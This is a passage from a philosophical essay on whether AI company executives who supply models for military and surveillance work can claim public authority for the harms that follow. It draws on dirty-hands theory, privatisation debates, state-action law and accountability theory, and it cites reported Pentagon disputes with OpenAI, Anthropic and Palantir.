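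C. A. J. Coady, who wrote the encyclopedia's entry on dirty hands, argues that authority to carry out a task does not bring permission to do whatever the task requires. A creditor can authorise a debt collector to recover a large debt, but that does not permit the collector to torture the debtor, even if nothing else will produce the money. Likewise, electing people to govern does not authorise everything they believe good government requires, and hiring a company to help defend the country authorises still less.

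Coady rejects the reply that politics is different because so much depends on it. He argues that few political decisions are momentous enough to set aside the moral limits that bind everyone else, which helps to explain why Walzer kept tightening his conditions. High stakes are not unique to governments either. A mother trying to keep her children alive in a refugee camp may feel as strongly as any head of state that necessity overrides the rules, but this does not give her public authority.

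A better reply is that some debt collectors do have special permissions. A bailiff with a court order may take a debtor's car, which would be theft if a neighbour did it. The court has authorised this means of collecting the debt, but not torture. So authority may still be passed on despite the objection, but it must cover the means as well as the purpose. In the invented example, the ministry's request covers supplying a model with a known error rate. It would not cover secretly training the model on citizens' medical records, even if that cut the mistakes from 10 to 5.

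Precise instructions are still not enough. *Dirty Hands* (Hollis, 1982) begins with the massacre of Glencoe, in the Scottish Highlands, in February 1692. Captain Robert Campbell and his soldiers had been lodging peacefully with the MacDonalds for two weeks when he received secret orders to kill all of them under the age of seventy. The orders set the hour, cited the king's special command and gave the reason as "the good and safety of the country". The soldiers killed almost forty of their hosts on the spot, and many more died of exposure in a blizzard.

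Campbell had exact instructions from a superior, but he could not point to anyone with the right to order a massacre of people who had just sworn allegiance to the king. An executive who receives a government request is in a better position in one respect, because a civilian can usually decline. A mandate may also reduce the number of decisions that an executive has to make alone, but the executive must still decide whether the officials could rightly order the act.

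The debt collector also shows how the executive differs from the minister. The politician in Walzer's torture case breaks the law as well as a moral rule, and Coady notes that leaders with dirty hands often act illegally or against the policies that won them election. Such a leader remains in office and has to face courts, legislators and voters. An executive who goes beyond what officials have authorised holds no public office and acts as a private person. A borrowed mandate can therefore cover, at most, acts that officials may lawfully order but that still wrong somebody, which excludes the extreme cases that have interested philosophers most.

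### Whether citizens share the dirt

If an executive acts for the public, the public should be implicated in what the executive does. Anyone who finds it absurd to connect ordinary voters with a company's targeting errors therefore has a reason to doubt that those voters authorised the company.

In *The Problem of Dirty Hands in Democracies*, Nick (2019) argues that citizens share responsibility for dirty-handed decisions to the extent that they voluntarily take part in the decision or in the wider democratic process. She criticises earlier writers for treating the whole public as equally responsible. She also rejects the picture of a lone leader with dirty hands, because politicians work with many other officials who may get their hands dirty too. An executive who helps to carry out a public decision could reasonably be added to that group. On Nick's account, someone who campaigned for the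 war in the invented example would bear more responsibility for the ten buildings than someone who voted against it, and a child would bear none.

Coady is more sceptical. He imagines leaders who torture an innocent child to make the child's parent reveal where a bomb is. Some citizens will think the leaders should have refused, and others will think they did the right thing and that it was not immoral. Neither group has endorsed a necessary wrong, so it is implausible that every citizen has dirty hands merely by being a citizen. This is a stronger objection to Thompson's claim of consent than to Nick's view, because Nick ties responsibility to what people actually do.

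Secrecy makes authorisation harder to establish, and Archard treats the two as separate questions. Citizens who have never heard of a classified agreement cannot have approved its terms. A defender could answer that citizens approved something more general, such as a defence budget or a law that allows the military to hire contractors, and that a principal need not know every detail, just as the homeowner does not listen to each of the estate agent's phone calls.

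That answer is fair, but general approval may not extend to the details. Garcia-Godinez describes a company that tells its spokesperson to announce a new policy without saying which words to use. If the spokesperson uses insulting language, the company has announced the policy, but the insults may not be the company's. Citizens might similarly have authorised their government to use AI in the country's defence without having authorised it to accept ten mistakes in 500. Somebody closer to the decision has to accept that figure for them. If a minister accepts it, the decision is still made under the public's authority. But if the executive chooses the figure and the minister never sees it, the executive alone has made the most important moral decision in the example.

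According to de Wijze, democracy changes the problem of dirty hands because politicians have to account for themselves to the public and some of their moral pollution may pass to the citizens. He has also argued that all citizens, including those who opposed the decision, should help compensate the victims, perhaps through higher taxes. Coady doubts that dissenters are tainted, but he accepts that they may have a duty to help repair the damage. A person can owe repair without being guilty, as heirs to stolen property sometimes do.

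Even on the sceptical view, taxpayers bear at least part of the cost of compensating the ten families if the executive in the invented example has a valid mandate and stays within it. Without a mandate, the company has a weaker case for asking taxpayers to contribute. Citizens therefore have a practical reason to care how easily an executive can claim to act for them.

### What a valid mandate would need

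A borrowed mandate would have to meet conditions of scope, source and revocability.

The scope of the executive's authority has to be clear enough for someone else to check whether the executive kept to it. Authority to "support national security" would be too broad, because it could cover almost anything. In the invented example, the ministry would have to specify that the model is for analysing the flagged sites, what error rate is acceptable, and who may change the settings. The executive could still use judgement within those limits. Garcia-Godinez adds that improper conduct can take an act outside its authority, as when a chief executive accepts a kickback to close a deal. A hidden financial interest in recommending more strikes could have the same effect, though open payment under a contract need not, since otherwise no paid agent could act for anyone.

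The authority must also originate with someone entitled to act, and each person in the chain must have had the power to pass it on. Garcia-Godinez thinks only democratic constitutions allow states to authorise others to act in their citizens' interests, so a contractor to a dictatorship could not have a mandate from its people. In a democracy, an official without the legal power to approve the work could not give a contractor that mandate either. An informal request would rarely be enough, because it leaves little record of what the official approved.

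The proxy relation is too weak for this purpose in one respect. Garcia-Godinez says that a proxy must carry out the authorised action but need not act in the principal's best interests. People expect more of someone who acts with a public mandate. An executive who supplied exactly the model the ministry requested, knowing that a cheaper and safer one would do, might have kept to the terms of the authority and still have failed the public. The mandate would therefore have to include a duty to tell officials about such alternatives, even when doing so loses the company business.

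Finally, the public's institutions must be able to withdraw the authority in practice. Most partnerships give them the formal power to do so, but if the military relies on a single model, as Michael admitted the Pentagon had done, officials may keep using it long after they have lost confidence in the company. The executive must also stop when told to. In the invented example, a company that kept adjusting the model's targeting settings after the ministry withdrew its approval would be in the same position as the hacker, even if every adjustment made the strikes more accurate.

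## The case that a contract confers no public authority

Some philosophers would deny that a contract lets an executive act for the public, even if its scope is clear, an authorised official signed it and it is easy to cancel. They accept that a government can buy a company's help, as it buys fuel or catering, but not that this makes the company's decisions public. If they are right, the chain of authorisation from citizens stops at officials, and an executive who does a serious wrong under a contract does it as a private person.

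### Acts that only officials can perform

Suppose a judge sentences a man to a year in prison, and a neighbour who admires the judge locks him in a cellar for a year. The man loses as much freedom as the judge intended, but the state has not punished him. In *The Case Against Privatization* (2012), the legal philosophers Avihay Dorfman and Alon Harel argue that private prisons and mercenaries have the same defect. Even if a contractor does everything the state ordered, the act is still the contractor's own, so it does not count as carrying out the state's order.

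*Inherently Public Goods*, a 2024 book chapter, argues that the value of some goods depends on who provides them, and calls these goods "inherently public". On this view, punishment expresses a community's condemnation, and a security company cannot condemn anyone on the community's behalf. A war of self-defence is an exercise of sovereignty, so every act in it must be attributable to the sovereign. In *Outsourcing Violence?*, Harel argues that carrying out a decision to go to war is a governmental function, as making it is, and so rejects a compromise many people accept, in which only the state may declare war but mercenaries may fight it.

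Someone may do a job faithfully because they agree with the instructions, which Dorfman and Harel call fidelity by reason, or because the instructions come from the state, which they call fidelity by deference. They think only deference makes the act the state's. Alexander Volokh, a law professor who defends contracting out, details this part of their argument in *Elusive Employee-Contractor Distinction* (2012).

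In earlier work, Harel explains why agreement is not enough. If the state asks a passer-by to inflict a punishment, the passer-by should first consider whether the prisoner deserves it. The punishment then rests partly on one citizen's opinion of another, which Harel finds demeaning to the prisoner. By contrast, a prison guard who has decided that the job as a whole is worth doing may rely on the courts' judgment about each prisoner.

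The passer-by cannot solve the problem by promising to defer to the government, because government instructions leave gaps and there is no ready-made official viewpoint to fill them. Officials work out together what the state wants, in what Dorfman and Harel call a community of practice. Politicians must also be able to take part in this practice and change its course at every level, down to the civil servant who "happens to push the proverbial button".

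An AI contract can leave many such gaps. If an intelligence agency asks a company for a model that flags suspicious messages, somebody has to decide whether a joke about a bomb is suspicious and how to treat a journalist who writes to extremists for work. Inside the agency, analysts would settle this with their lawyers and superiors, and a minister could overrule them. At the company, a product team might settle it in an afternoon without any official knowing that the question had come up. On this account, the choice is the company's, even if the analysts would have made the same one.

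A contractor's legal position also differs from an official's, because a contract leaves the company some room to refuse what the government wants. In a passage that Volokh quotes in *What's (Fundamentally) Wrong with Privatization?* (2026), the two philosophers write that a public official "holds a mandate from the polity", while a private agent "holds a right against the polity". Anthropic used such a right when it refused to give up its limits on military use. A general who disliked a lawful order could resign but could not bargain over its terms.

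Executives who keep the most control over how the military uses their models are the furthest from public authority. An executive who accepts an "any lawful use" term comes closer to deferring to that authority, but only by giving up many of the decisions that a mandate borrowed from the government was supposed to cover.

Dorfman and Harel make an exception for wars whose purpose doesn't depend on any particular state, such as stopping a massacre abroad. They think anyone might fight such wars. An executive who defended military work as protection for free people everywhere could try to use this exception, and Altman and Amodei have sometimes written in similar terms. The executive would then have to stop claiming to act for the American public.

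*Against Privatization as Such* (2015), a later article by the same philosophers, extends their criticism to ordinary services, including trains and forestry. They argue that privatisation cuts citizens off from decisions and weakens their sense of shared responsibility. Citizens have reason to oppose any injustice, and they have an additional reason when officials commit it in their name. They remain responsible for hiring a contractor, choosing a suitable one and watching what it does. On this view, voters might be responsible for a careless choice of AI supplier without sharing the blame for an error rate that the supplier set by itself.

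### Whether a company can behave like an official

Volokh's main objection is that a private company could adopt the way of working that Dorfman and Harel describe. He imagines a contract to launch one type of missile at one address, with the government free to abort the operation at any moment. Dorfman and Harel accept that an act a contractor performs is still the state's if the instructions are complete enough.

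His more ambitious example is an imaginary company, Volokh, Inc., with a programme called Rent-a-Bureaucrat. The company trains civil servants and lends them to agencies, where they wear the agency's uniform, learn its habits and obey its managers. It promises never to interfere and profits from its lower training costs. Dorfman and Harel would have to count these workers as public officials, although a private firm employs them and shareholders profit from their work.

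This is a good objection to a ban on contracting out. AI companies could lend engineers to an agency on similar terms, and those engineers might well act for the public. But the authority would belong to the engineers, under the agency's orders. The head of Volokh, Inc. has promised not to interfere in any public decision, and the missile contractor has nothing left to decide. Neither example shows a chief executive with a mandate to use their own judgement.

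Volokh also points to public bodies that politicians cannot direct. Juries decide whether people go to prison, and a politician who tried to influence one would commit a crime. The Federal Trade Commission makes rules, and the law has shielded its commissioners from removal by the president, though that protection is now constitutionally doubtful. Dorfman and Harel reply that the public gives such bodies independence for its own benefit and can take it back. Volokh answers that a government can take back a contractor's freedom more easily. It can let the contract expire, or break it and pay damages, whereas limiting an agency's independence takes a new statute.

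He is probably right about practical control, especially since federal agencies can usually cancel a contract when it suits them. But a juror or commissioner has a role only because the law created it for a public purpose. A company's board appoints its chief executive, who keeps the job when the government contract ends. The power to cancel the contract lets the public stop the executive's work, but it doesn't show that the executive did the work in the public's name.

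The legal philosopher John Gardner thought it futile to look for a conceptual barrier to privatisation. In remarks discussed in Jotwell, an online journal of legal reviews, he described a gradual transfer of political power to large corporations. He wanted to know whether companies could compete with the state "on quality of government itself", which depends on much more than how well they run a prison or deliver the post. His approach leaves room for evidence that a particular partnership works well, but it also gives a reason for suspicion that doesn't require a theory of whose act a missile launch is.

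### The company that met its targets

In *The Privatized State* (2020), Chiara Cordelli, a political philosopher at the University of Chicago, argues that Dorfman and Harel rely too much on a disputed view of punishment and that their argument covers too few cases. She offers an argument that applies to any decision that changes people's rights and duties. Catalyst's *Democracy Is the Answer to Privatization* (2023) presents the book as a case for public services that rests on democratic legitimacy as well as on the harm privatisation does.

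The argument comes from Kant's idea that a free person is not subject to another individual's will. If a stranger decides what you owe your neighbour, you are under the stranger's power, even if the decision is wise. Democratic law avoids this, in Cordelli's view, because it comes from a procedure that everyone has reason to accept. But the problem returns when someone must apply a vague law, so she worries about civil servants as well as contractors. She wants elected leaders to direct officials, a professional ethos to keep private purposes out of their decisions, and panels of citizens chosen by lot to have a veto over some regulations.

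As Volokh explains, Cordelli sets four conditions for acting in another's name. The agent must have valid authority, act intentionally, not act for reasons that the role excludes, and stay within the task as the principal understood it. She thinks contractors often fail to meet the last two. Her example is WorkOpts, a company that American states hired to provide welfare services. Its contracts required it to serve 1,200 people a year and place at least 10 per cent of them in jobs. Its parent company also demanded an 8 per cent profit, and the time caseworkers spent with each person fell drastically.

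WorkOpts formally met its contracts, but Cordelli denies that its managers acted in the government's name, because they interpreted their duties in light of a profit target that no official could have used as a reason. Her objection depends on whether money shapes the decision, and she does not assume that contractors are greedier than civil servants, who also work for a salary. An AI company could go wrong in the same way, without taking a bribe or breaching its contract, if the contract rewarded it for every useful lead and its engineers responded by flagging more people.

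A different corporate form would help only a little. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. That may protect some decisions from commercial pressure, but the company chose the purpose, and citizens cannot enforce it. Dorfman and Harel apply their argument to non-profit organisations too, because these serve ideals of their own.

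Volokh replies that public employees also act for bad reasons, such as laziness or enjoyment of power over the people they are supposed to help. Cordelli answers that an official who does this has corrupted the office, while a company that pursues profit is working as its owners intended. Volokh also doubts that any real democracy meets her standards, since so many citizens think their opponents are acting in bad faith. If he is right, officials have a weaker mandate than they suppose, and an executive who relies on that mandate has no more authority than they do.

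Cordelli also worries about the cumulative effect of contracts. A government that hires out its work loses the people who know how to do it, so it struggles to check its contractors and hires others to do the checking. She thinks a single contract may be harmless, but beyond some threshold each new one is wrong. Volokh objects that you can judge a painter's work without being able to paint a house. This objection is much weaker for AI models, because officials often lack the expertise to see how the models fail and have asked the suppliers to forecast the risks.

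### What a contract would have to say

The main reply to all these arguments is that governments can write public duties into their contracts. In *Extending Public Law Norms Through Privatization* (2003), Jody Freeman, an American scholar of administrative law, argued that because companies want government money, officials can require them to accept public standards in return. Contracting out could bring private firms under public norms instead of shrinking the state. In her earlier article, *Contracting State*, she predicted growing pressure for contracts to absorb norms of "fairness, rationality, and accountability" as governments handed over more of their traditional work.

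To answer Dorfman and Harel, a contract would have to let officials direct the company's choices during the work and end the arrangement without paying damages. For the message-reading model, an official could order a change in how readily the model flagged people, and the company could not install a new version without approval. The company would also have to tell officials about the gaps its engineers had found in the instructions, because a power to intervene is of little use to officials who don't know that anyone has made a decision.

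Cordelli's argument implies limits on the company's reasons for acting. Its pay could not rise with the number of people its model flagged, and its management could not add a profit target that conflicted with the public task. Volokh suggests that contracts could impose fiduciary duties, which are duties of loyalty like those lawyers owe their clients. An engineer with such a duty would have to report a fault even if the company lost its contract renewal as a result.

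The people affected also need rights. Volokh mentions statutes that would hold contractors to the same rules on fair procedure and access to records as federal agencies. Someone the police detained because a model wrongly flagged them would need to learn that a model was involved, challenge the result before a person able to correct it, and have some way to enforce these rights. People usually cannot enforce a contract they did not sign, so the contract or a statute would have to give them that right. Where secrecy prevented them from using these rights, a court or legislative committee with access to the classified record would have to examine the case on their behalf.

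An "any lawful use" term stops the company from restricting the government's choices, but it does not give a wrongly detained person a hearing or keep commercial motives out of the engineering. An "other transaction" agreement also starts without the standard purchasing safeguards, so the Pentagon and the company would have to negotiate these protections.

Cordelli doubts that companies would accept such heavy obligations. Volokh would invite bids to find out, since some firms may agree to almost anything at the right price. Cordelli's doubt is more plausible for OpenAI or Google, which could easily do without the Pentagon's money, than for a company like Palantir. She adds that a firm that accepted all the obligations would no longer be private in the sense that matters. Volokh welcomes that result and would call it successful privatisation.

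Freeman's reply refutes the claim that no contract could ever meet public standards, but it does not help an executive whose own contract lacks the terms needed to meet them. Volokh himself says that the absence of such terms may be a good reason for voters to oppose a real proposal, even though philosophers should consider what a better contract could achieve. An executive who claims a mandate has to rely on the contract the company signed, and better terms would leave more of the important choices to officials.

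### A private school with public money

Under American constitutional law, public payment also does not amount to public authority. The Constitution's guarantees of free speech and fair procedure mostly restrain government, so someone who invokes them against a private organisation must show "state action", meaning conduct that courts can fairly attribute to the state. *Rendell-Baker v. Kohn*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 1982, concerned a private school in Massachusetts for teenagers who had struggled in ordinary schools, many because of drugs, alcohol or behavioural problems. None of its roughly 50 students paid tuition. Public funds had in recent years supplied at least 90 per cent of the school's operating budget, and 99 per cent in one year.

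The school dismissed a counsellor who had supported students' demands for a larger role in hiring. Later, five teachers told the president of the school's board that they were forming a union, and the school dismissed them the next day. All six sued, arguing that the school had violated their constitutional rights.

They lost by seven votes to two. Chief Justice Burger compared the school with private companies that build roads or ships for the government. He wrote that such companies' acts do not become the government's because of their "significant or even total engagement in performing public contracts". Massachusetts regulated the school closely, down to the ratio of students to teachers, but no regulation had compelled or influenced the dismissals. Serving the public was not enough either, because the state had never been the only provider of that kind of education. Justice Marshall,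 who dissented with Justice Brennan, thought the school's funding, regulation and legal duties tied it so closely to the state that its acts were the state's.

The leading AI companies depend far less on public money than the school did. The 2025 Pentagon awards were at most around 2 per cent of annual revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic, and even Palantir earned less than half of its revenue from the US government. If receiving 99 per cent of its funding from public money did not make the school a public body, these smaller shares cannot make an AI company one.

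A small share of government funding does not rule out state action either, because courts look at the particular decision and the government's part in it. In *Blum v. Yaretsky*, decided the same day, the Supreme Court said that a state can be responsible for a private decision if it used coercion or gave enough encouragement, "either overt or covert". A private party can also become a state actor by working with officials to violate someone's rights. The Court gave the example of a restaurant that conspired with a sheriff against a white teacher who had come in with six Black students. If an agency pressed an AI company to hand over a critic's messages, the company's compliance might therefore be state action even if the agency paid it nothing.

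The type of work also affects whether a company counts as a state actor. Volokh notes that courts treat private prisons as state actors towards their inmates because imprisonment is traditionally a job for the state alone. A company that took over part of a military operation might fall under the same rule. American courts allow companies to run prisons and make them respect prisoners' constitutional rights, whereas Dorfman and Harel think a private prison cannot truly punish anyone.

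If a court found that an AI company's conduct was state action, the company would have constitutional duties towards the people it affects, but its executives would not gain the mandate that the argument for dirty hands needs. The finding would not settle whether the company shares the government's immunity from lawsuits, and even that immunity would not give it permission to do wrong.

### Executives who claim no mandate

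An executive could accept this argument and stop claiming to act for the public. People outside politics get dirty hands too, so perhaps an executive can, simply as someone who faced a terrible choice.

Michael Stocker defends this wider view in *Plural and Conflicting Values* (1990). He draws on Aristotle's example of a tyrant who holds a man's parents and children and orders him to do something shameful. The man may be right to obey and still have reason to be ashamed, whether or not he holds public office. For Stocker, the act is dirty because it betrays a person, a value or a principle.

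Stephen de Wijze thinks people get dirty hands because of immoral circumstances that others have created. He calls the fitting response "tragic-remorse", which includes a need to explain the act to those it affected and repair the harm as far as possible. Lisa Tessman sees a conflict between two questions, what ought to happen and what I ought to do. Someone who acts only on the first becomes a kind of administrator of outcomes and may do something they could not otherwise contemplate. The executive who supplied the message-reading model fits her description well. It may be better that the police stop the attack, but it doesn't follow that the executive should have helped search millions of private messages.

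In business ethics, Muel Kaptein and Johan Wempe use "dirty hands" more loosely in *The Balanced Company* (2002), for conflicts between the legitimate claims of people with a stake in a company. A firm that closes one factory to save the jobs at another would face such a conflict. Many of these conflicts involve no serious moral wrong, so they would not count as dirty hands in the stricter sense, but the book shows that managers regularly face claims they cannot all meet.

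A hypothetical case from business meets the stricter test. The police in a repressive country tell the head of a messaging company that they will arrest forty of her employees unless she hands over an activist's messages. She complies. This may have been her best choice, but she has betrayed the activist, who trusted the company. She owes it to him to admit what she did and to help him however she can. It would be odd to say that she cannot have dirty hands because nobody elected her.

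An AI executive can therefore do a real wrong for good reasons and carry a moral remainder afterwards. But the head of the messaging company does not share her guilt with the country's citizens, and she cannot ask them to pay compensation for the harm. The same is true of an executive who supplies a faulty surveillance model on private judgement alone. The company would owe the victims compensation from its own money, and the executive could not defend the decision to them by saying that the public had asked for the model.

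The private route also gives the executive no general right to put the public at risk. Private people may sometimes harm others in an emergency. In *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co.* (1910), a crew kept their ship tied to someone else's dock during a violent storm, and the waves repeatedly threw the ship against the dock. Minnesota's highest court thought the crew had acted prudently but made the shipowner pay for the damage. That duty to pay, even though the crew had acted prudently, is close to a moral remainder in legal form.

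The crew had to decide during the storm, and the shipowner could compensate the dock's owner in full. AI executives usually negotiate with the government over weeks or months, so they have time to leave a public decision to officials. Their choices may also expose millions of people to harms that money cannot repair, such as imprisonment or death. De Wijze's condition is harder to meet for an executive who lobbied for surveillance work. Unlike the head of the messaging company, who did not ask the police to threaten her staff, that executive helped create the situation that later seemed to leave no good choice.

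### Whether a supplier has spattered hands

Rubenstein's idea of "spattered hands" may describe some suppliers better. She applied it to aid organisations whose food and medicine armed groups exploited. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she thinks these organisations do not have dirty hands because they do not intentionally harm anyone to prevent a great evil or achieve a great good. The encyclopedia also rejects the description "dirty hands" but leaves open how well "spattered hands" works as a category.

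The idea fits a company whose product someone else misuses. Suppose an AI company sells an army a translation model for field hospitals, and officers secretly use it to interrogate prisoners under torture. The company did not intend this, and the officers made the decision. Like the aid organisations, the company may have a reason to stay involved and keep supplying the model, because patients still need the translations. Meta could be in a similar position if a hostile army downloaded its Llama models, although Meta could not withdraw the copies the army already had.

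It fits a targeting contract less well. Militias that steal food defeat the purpose of the aid, but an air force that strikes the sites a targeting model confirms is using the product as the seller expected. In the case of the 500 sites, the ten mistaken confirmations are also failures of the company's model, so the executive cannot attribute them to misuse, even though the air force chose to drop the bombs.

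The consequences of leaving also differ. Hungry people may go without food when an aid organisation leaves a camp, but the Pentagon can often hire a competitor when an AI company turns down a contract. Since refusing would not then leave the country undefended, the executive needs evidence that the competitor's model would do more harm to justify accepting the contract. The company may also earn more as the military uses its model more, which gives it a reason to stay that the aid organisations in Rubenstein's example do not have.

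A supplier's position can also change over time. The company that sold the translation model had spattered hands when it first learned of the interrogations. If it then renews the contract without demanding safeguards, it knowingly helps the interrogators, and the executive needs a justification for the company's own conduct. The renewal is simply wrong unless the hospitals' need is great enough to justify it, in which case the executive may have dirty hands.

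## The case that partnership weakens accountability on both sides

A company that renews a contract after learning that its product helped torturers should have to explain itself to someone. Some critics think national-security partnerships make that less likely, because when something goes wrong, the company and the agency can each blame the other, so that nobody answers for it. This worries them more than whether an executive has borrowed a public mandate.

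### Who has to answer to whom

Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a court, a parliament, an auditor or a journalist. The consequences may be informal, such as a ruined reputation. A body other than the forum may impose them, so an ombudsman who cannot fine anyone still counts as a forum if parliament can act on the findings.

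This definition excludes much of what people call accountability. Publishing a document does not qualify, because nobody in particular has to examine it, and neither does consulting people before a decision, because accountability concerns what an actor has already done. In an update to *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), OpenAI announced that the Pentagon planned a working group of AI companies, cloud providers and its own officials, which OpenAI expected to be "an important forum for ongoing dialogue". The group would be a forum in Bovens's sense only if it could demand an explanation from a member and impose consequences if the explanation was inadequate.

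Even a powerful forum may not know whom to question. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), Dennis Thompson wrote that so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to say who is morally responsible for any of them. He called this the problem of many hands.

Suppose the police detain a teacher for three weeks because the message-reading model flagged a joke. The company's engineers had set a low threshold for flagging messages. A contractor had removed the display of the model's confidence level. Analysts had approved 300 names in an afternoon, and the police assumed the analysts had read the messages. Each helped cause the detention, and each can say that someone else should have caught the mistake.

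In *Designing Responsibility* (2017), Thompson argues that people give up on individual responsibility too soon in such cases. He holds a person responsible if their conduct helped cause the outcome and they did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. Ignorance does not excuse them if it was negligent. The company's chief executive need only have foreseen that a model set to flag generously would probably catch innocent people if the analysts were in a hurry, and need not have foreseen the teacher's joke.

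Thompson also rejects the excuse that someone else would have done the same thing. If it clears one person, it clears every possible replacement, and nobody is responsible. According to Tillipman, Altman told OpenAI staff that at least one competitor, presumably xAI, would effectively tell the government "We'll do whatever you want". That may be a reason for OpenAI to take a contract on better terms, but it would not excuse a harm that OpenAI then helped to cause, because xAI could say the same about OpenAI.

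When many people contribute to a decision, government departments usually assign responsibility through hierarchy. The minister answers to parliament for the whole department and then disciplines any subordinates who made mistakes. A partnership has two hierarchies with no common head, so neither the defence secretary nor the chief executive can discipline both the government's analysts and the company's engineers.

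Radeljić (2026), in *Genocide by Algorithm in Gaza*, makes a harsher claim about Israel's use of AI targeting, arguing that responsibility splits among designers, data engineers, military controllers and political leaders until it becomes "a mechanism of evasion". His article is polemical, and the problem of many hands can arise even when nobody wants to evade blame, as the people who detained the teacher could all have been acting in good faith.

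### The company says the government decides

Altman told OpenAI employees that they do not make operational decisions. He said the Pentagon would listen to the company's technical expertise but did not want its opinion on whether particular military actions were good ideas, according to NDTV's *Sam Altman Tells Staff OpenAI Has No Say Over Pentagon Decisions*. An employee might approve of the strike on Iran and disapprove of the invasion of Venezuela, he said, but "You don't get to weigh in on that" (quoted in The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says company doesn’t ‘get to make operational decisions’*).

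There is a good democratic argument for this position, since voters did not choose OpenAI's staff to decide which wars to fight. But the company has kept some important decisions for itself. OpenAI says it retains "full discretion" over its safety stack, the layers of controls that determine what its models will do for users. Fortune (2026) reported that Altman told staff the government would not force the company to override a model's refusal. OpenAI therefore decides which requests its models refuse, and the Pentagon decides what to do with the answers. If a model helps with something it should have refused, both decisions contributed to the result, but "the government decides" accounts only for the Pentagon's.

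### The government blames the product

Hegseth has argued that the government, not the vendor, should determine what counts as lawful military use, according to Tech Policy Press. If officials followed that principle consistently, they would also answer for the results. In the dispute with Anthropic, however, the Pentagon said the danger came from the company's rules. Emil Michael told CNBC that the policy preferences built into Claude could leave troops with "ineffective weapons", as Gizmodo reported. On a podcast, he said he did not want Lockheed Martin to use Claude to design weapons because he did not "trust what the outputs may be" (quoted in Semafor).

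Michael's remarks suggest that officials would have an explanation ready if a weapon failed. They are not evidence that officials have dodged blame for an actual failure, because he was warning about what might happen, in the middle of a contract dispute. Torpey (2026) reports in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* that after a US strike hit a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026, officials partly blamed overreliance on Palantir's Maven software, and Palantir denied responsibility for the underlying data.

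### What outsiders cannot read

A forum would need to see the contract to choose between such accounts. OpenAI has published excerpts from its agreement but did not supply specific wording when The Intercept (2026) asked for it in March.

The outlet's lawsuit later produced a document under which the Pentagon was to receive OpenAI models with "minimal refusal rates", meaning they would rarely turn down a request. A government lawyer confirmed that this was the signed version of the contract. The lawyer withdrew the confirmation hours later, after reporters had contacted OpenAI, and days after that said the document was not final. OpenAI said that the Pentagon had proposed the wording and dropped it when the company objected. The Pentagon said the phrase was in none of its active contracts with OpenAI. Neither supplied the final text, according to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI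 for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026). An amendment dated 27 February has the same heading as the disputed passage, but censors blacked out everything beneath it.

The denials may well be true, but the public has only the word of the two organisations whose conduct is in question. The same amendment's "System Oversight" section is also completely blacked out, and The Intercept found no equivalent in the documents released for Google and xAI. The government cited military secrecy and corporate confidentiality as its reasons for withholding descriptions of some of the work it had added to the contracts. A government laboratory would have far less use for corporate confidentiality as a reason, so in this respect a partnership makes secrecy easier.

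Sometimes the information needed for accountability may not exist. In February 2024, US aircraft struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, and a senior military technology official said that Project Maven's algorithms had helped to identify them. The military later accepted that it had killed a civilian, and Airwars, a group that investigates civilian deaths, identified him as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. His family received a letter of condolence but, his brother says, no compensation. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) reports that a spokesperson first said there was no indication that AI had played any part in the targeting, then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes the official had described. If the military cannot tell, no court or committee could establish whether a supplier's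 model contributed to al-Rawi's death.

### Rules made between two parties

Tillipman calls the way the United States now governs military AI "regulation by contract". More and more of the rules come from agreements between the government and individual companies. These agreements bind only the parties that signed them, who can rewrite them whenever they agree to, whereas a statute passes through public debate, binds every company and stays in force until legislators change it.

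The terms of OpenAI's 27 February 2026 agreement changed within days. Hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees had signed an open letter in support of Anthropic, and users organised a boycott. On 2 March Altman used X to post new wording on domestic surveillance. The new terms may be an improvement, but no legislator voted on them and no court reviewed them. People who feared surveillance could influence the terms only through public pressure.

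Such terms can also spread to agencies that did not negotiate them. The Pentagon is the government's largest buyer of technology, so its requirements can become de facto rules well beyond the military, according to Axios' *AI policy's new power center* (2026). By March the General Services Administration, which manages purchasing for much of the civilian government, had drafted a clause that would forbid AI systems from refusing work because of a supplier's own policies.

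Whatever contract a company signs, the government must still obey the surveillance statutes and the Fourth Amendment, which protects people from unreasonable searches. The contracts settle how those laws apply to models whose abilities legislators never considered, and in practice the government usually interprets the law first. A company that disagrees may not get a ruling until months or years after the use it objected to.

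Regulation by contract also lets Congress avoid responsibility. The agency can say that the company accepted the terms, the company can say that the use was lawful, and legislators can treat the matter as a purchasing dispute. Amodei said that Congress needed to act but "doesn't move fast", and that in the meantime Anthropic could judge what its models reliably do. Hegseth objected to letting "unelected tech executives" decide how the military conducts itself. In the magazine Compact, Conor McGlynn points out that both men claimed to speak for American values. There was no hearing or bill through which a voter who disagreed with both of them could object.

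### Too dependent to punish

For Bovens, accountability requires that the actor may face consequences. Dependence makes them less likely, because an agency that cannot stop using a product is badly placed to punish its supplier for a fault in it. Fortune (2026) reported in February that Claude was one of the few language models cleared for certain classified settings and that removing it could take months. US forces reportedly used Anthropic's models in strikes on Iran even as the contract was ending, according to Chatham House's *Anthropic’s feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026).

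Palantir is even harder to replace. The ceiling on its Maven contract passed $1 billion in May 2025, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*. In March 2026 the Pentagon made the system a "program of record", a status meant to secure its funding. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) criticises the Pentagon for having no rule that requires a pause, an independent audit and a public accounting after grave harm to civilians. Torpey reports that several former senior officers now work for Palantir, some of them with high-level clearances at the headquarters of the command responsible for the Middle East. Thompson warns that officials are less likely to judge an industry independently if they hope to work in it.

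The companies also depend on the government's goodwill. Altman told staff he hoped OpenAI's models would be good enough for the government to work with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them". An executive who needs that goodwill has a reason not to complain about how officials use the product.

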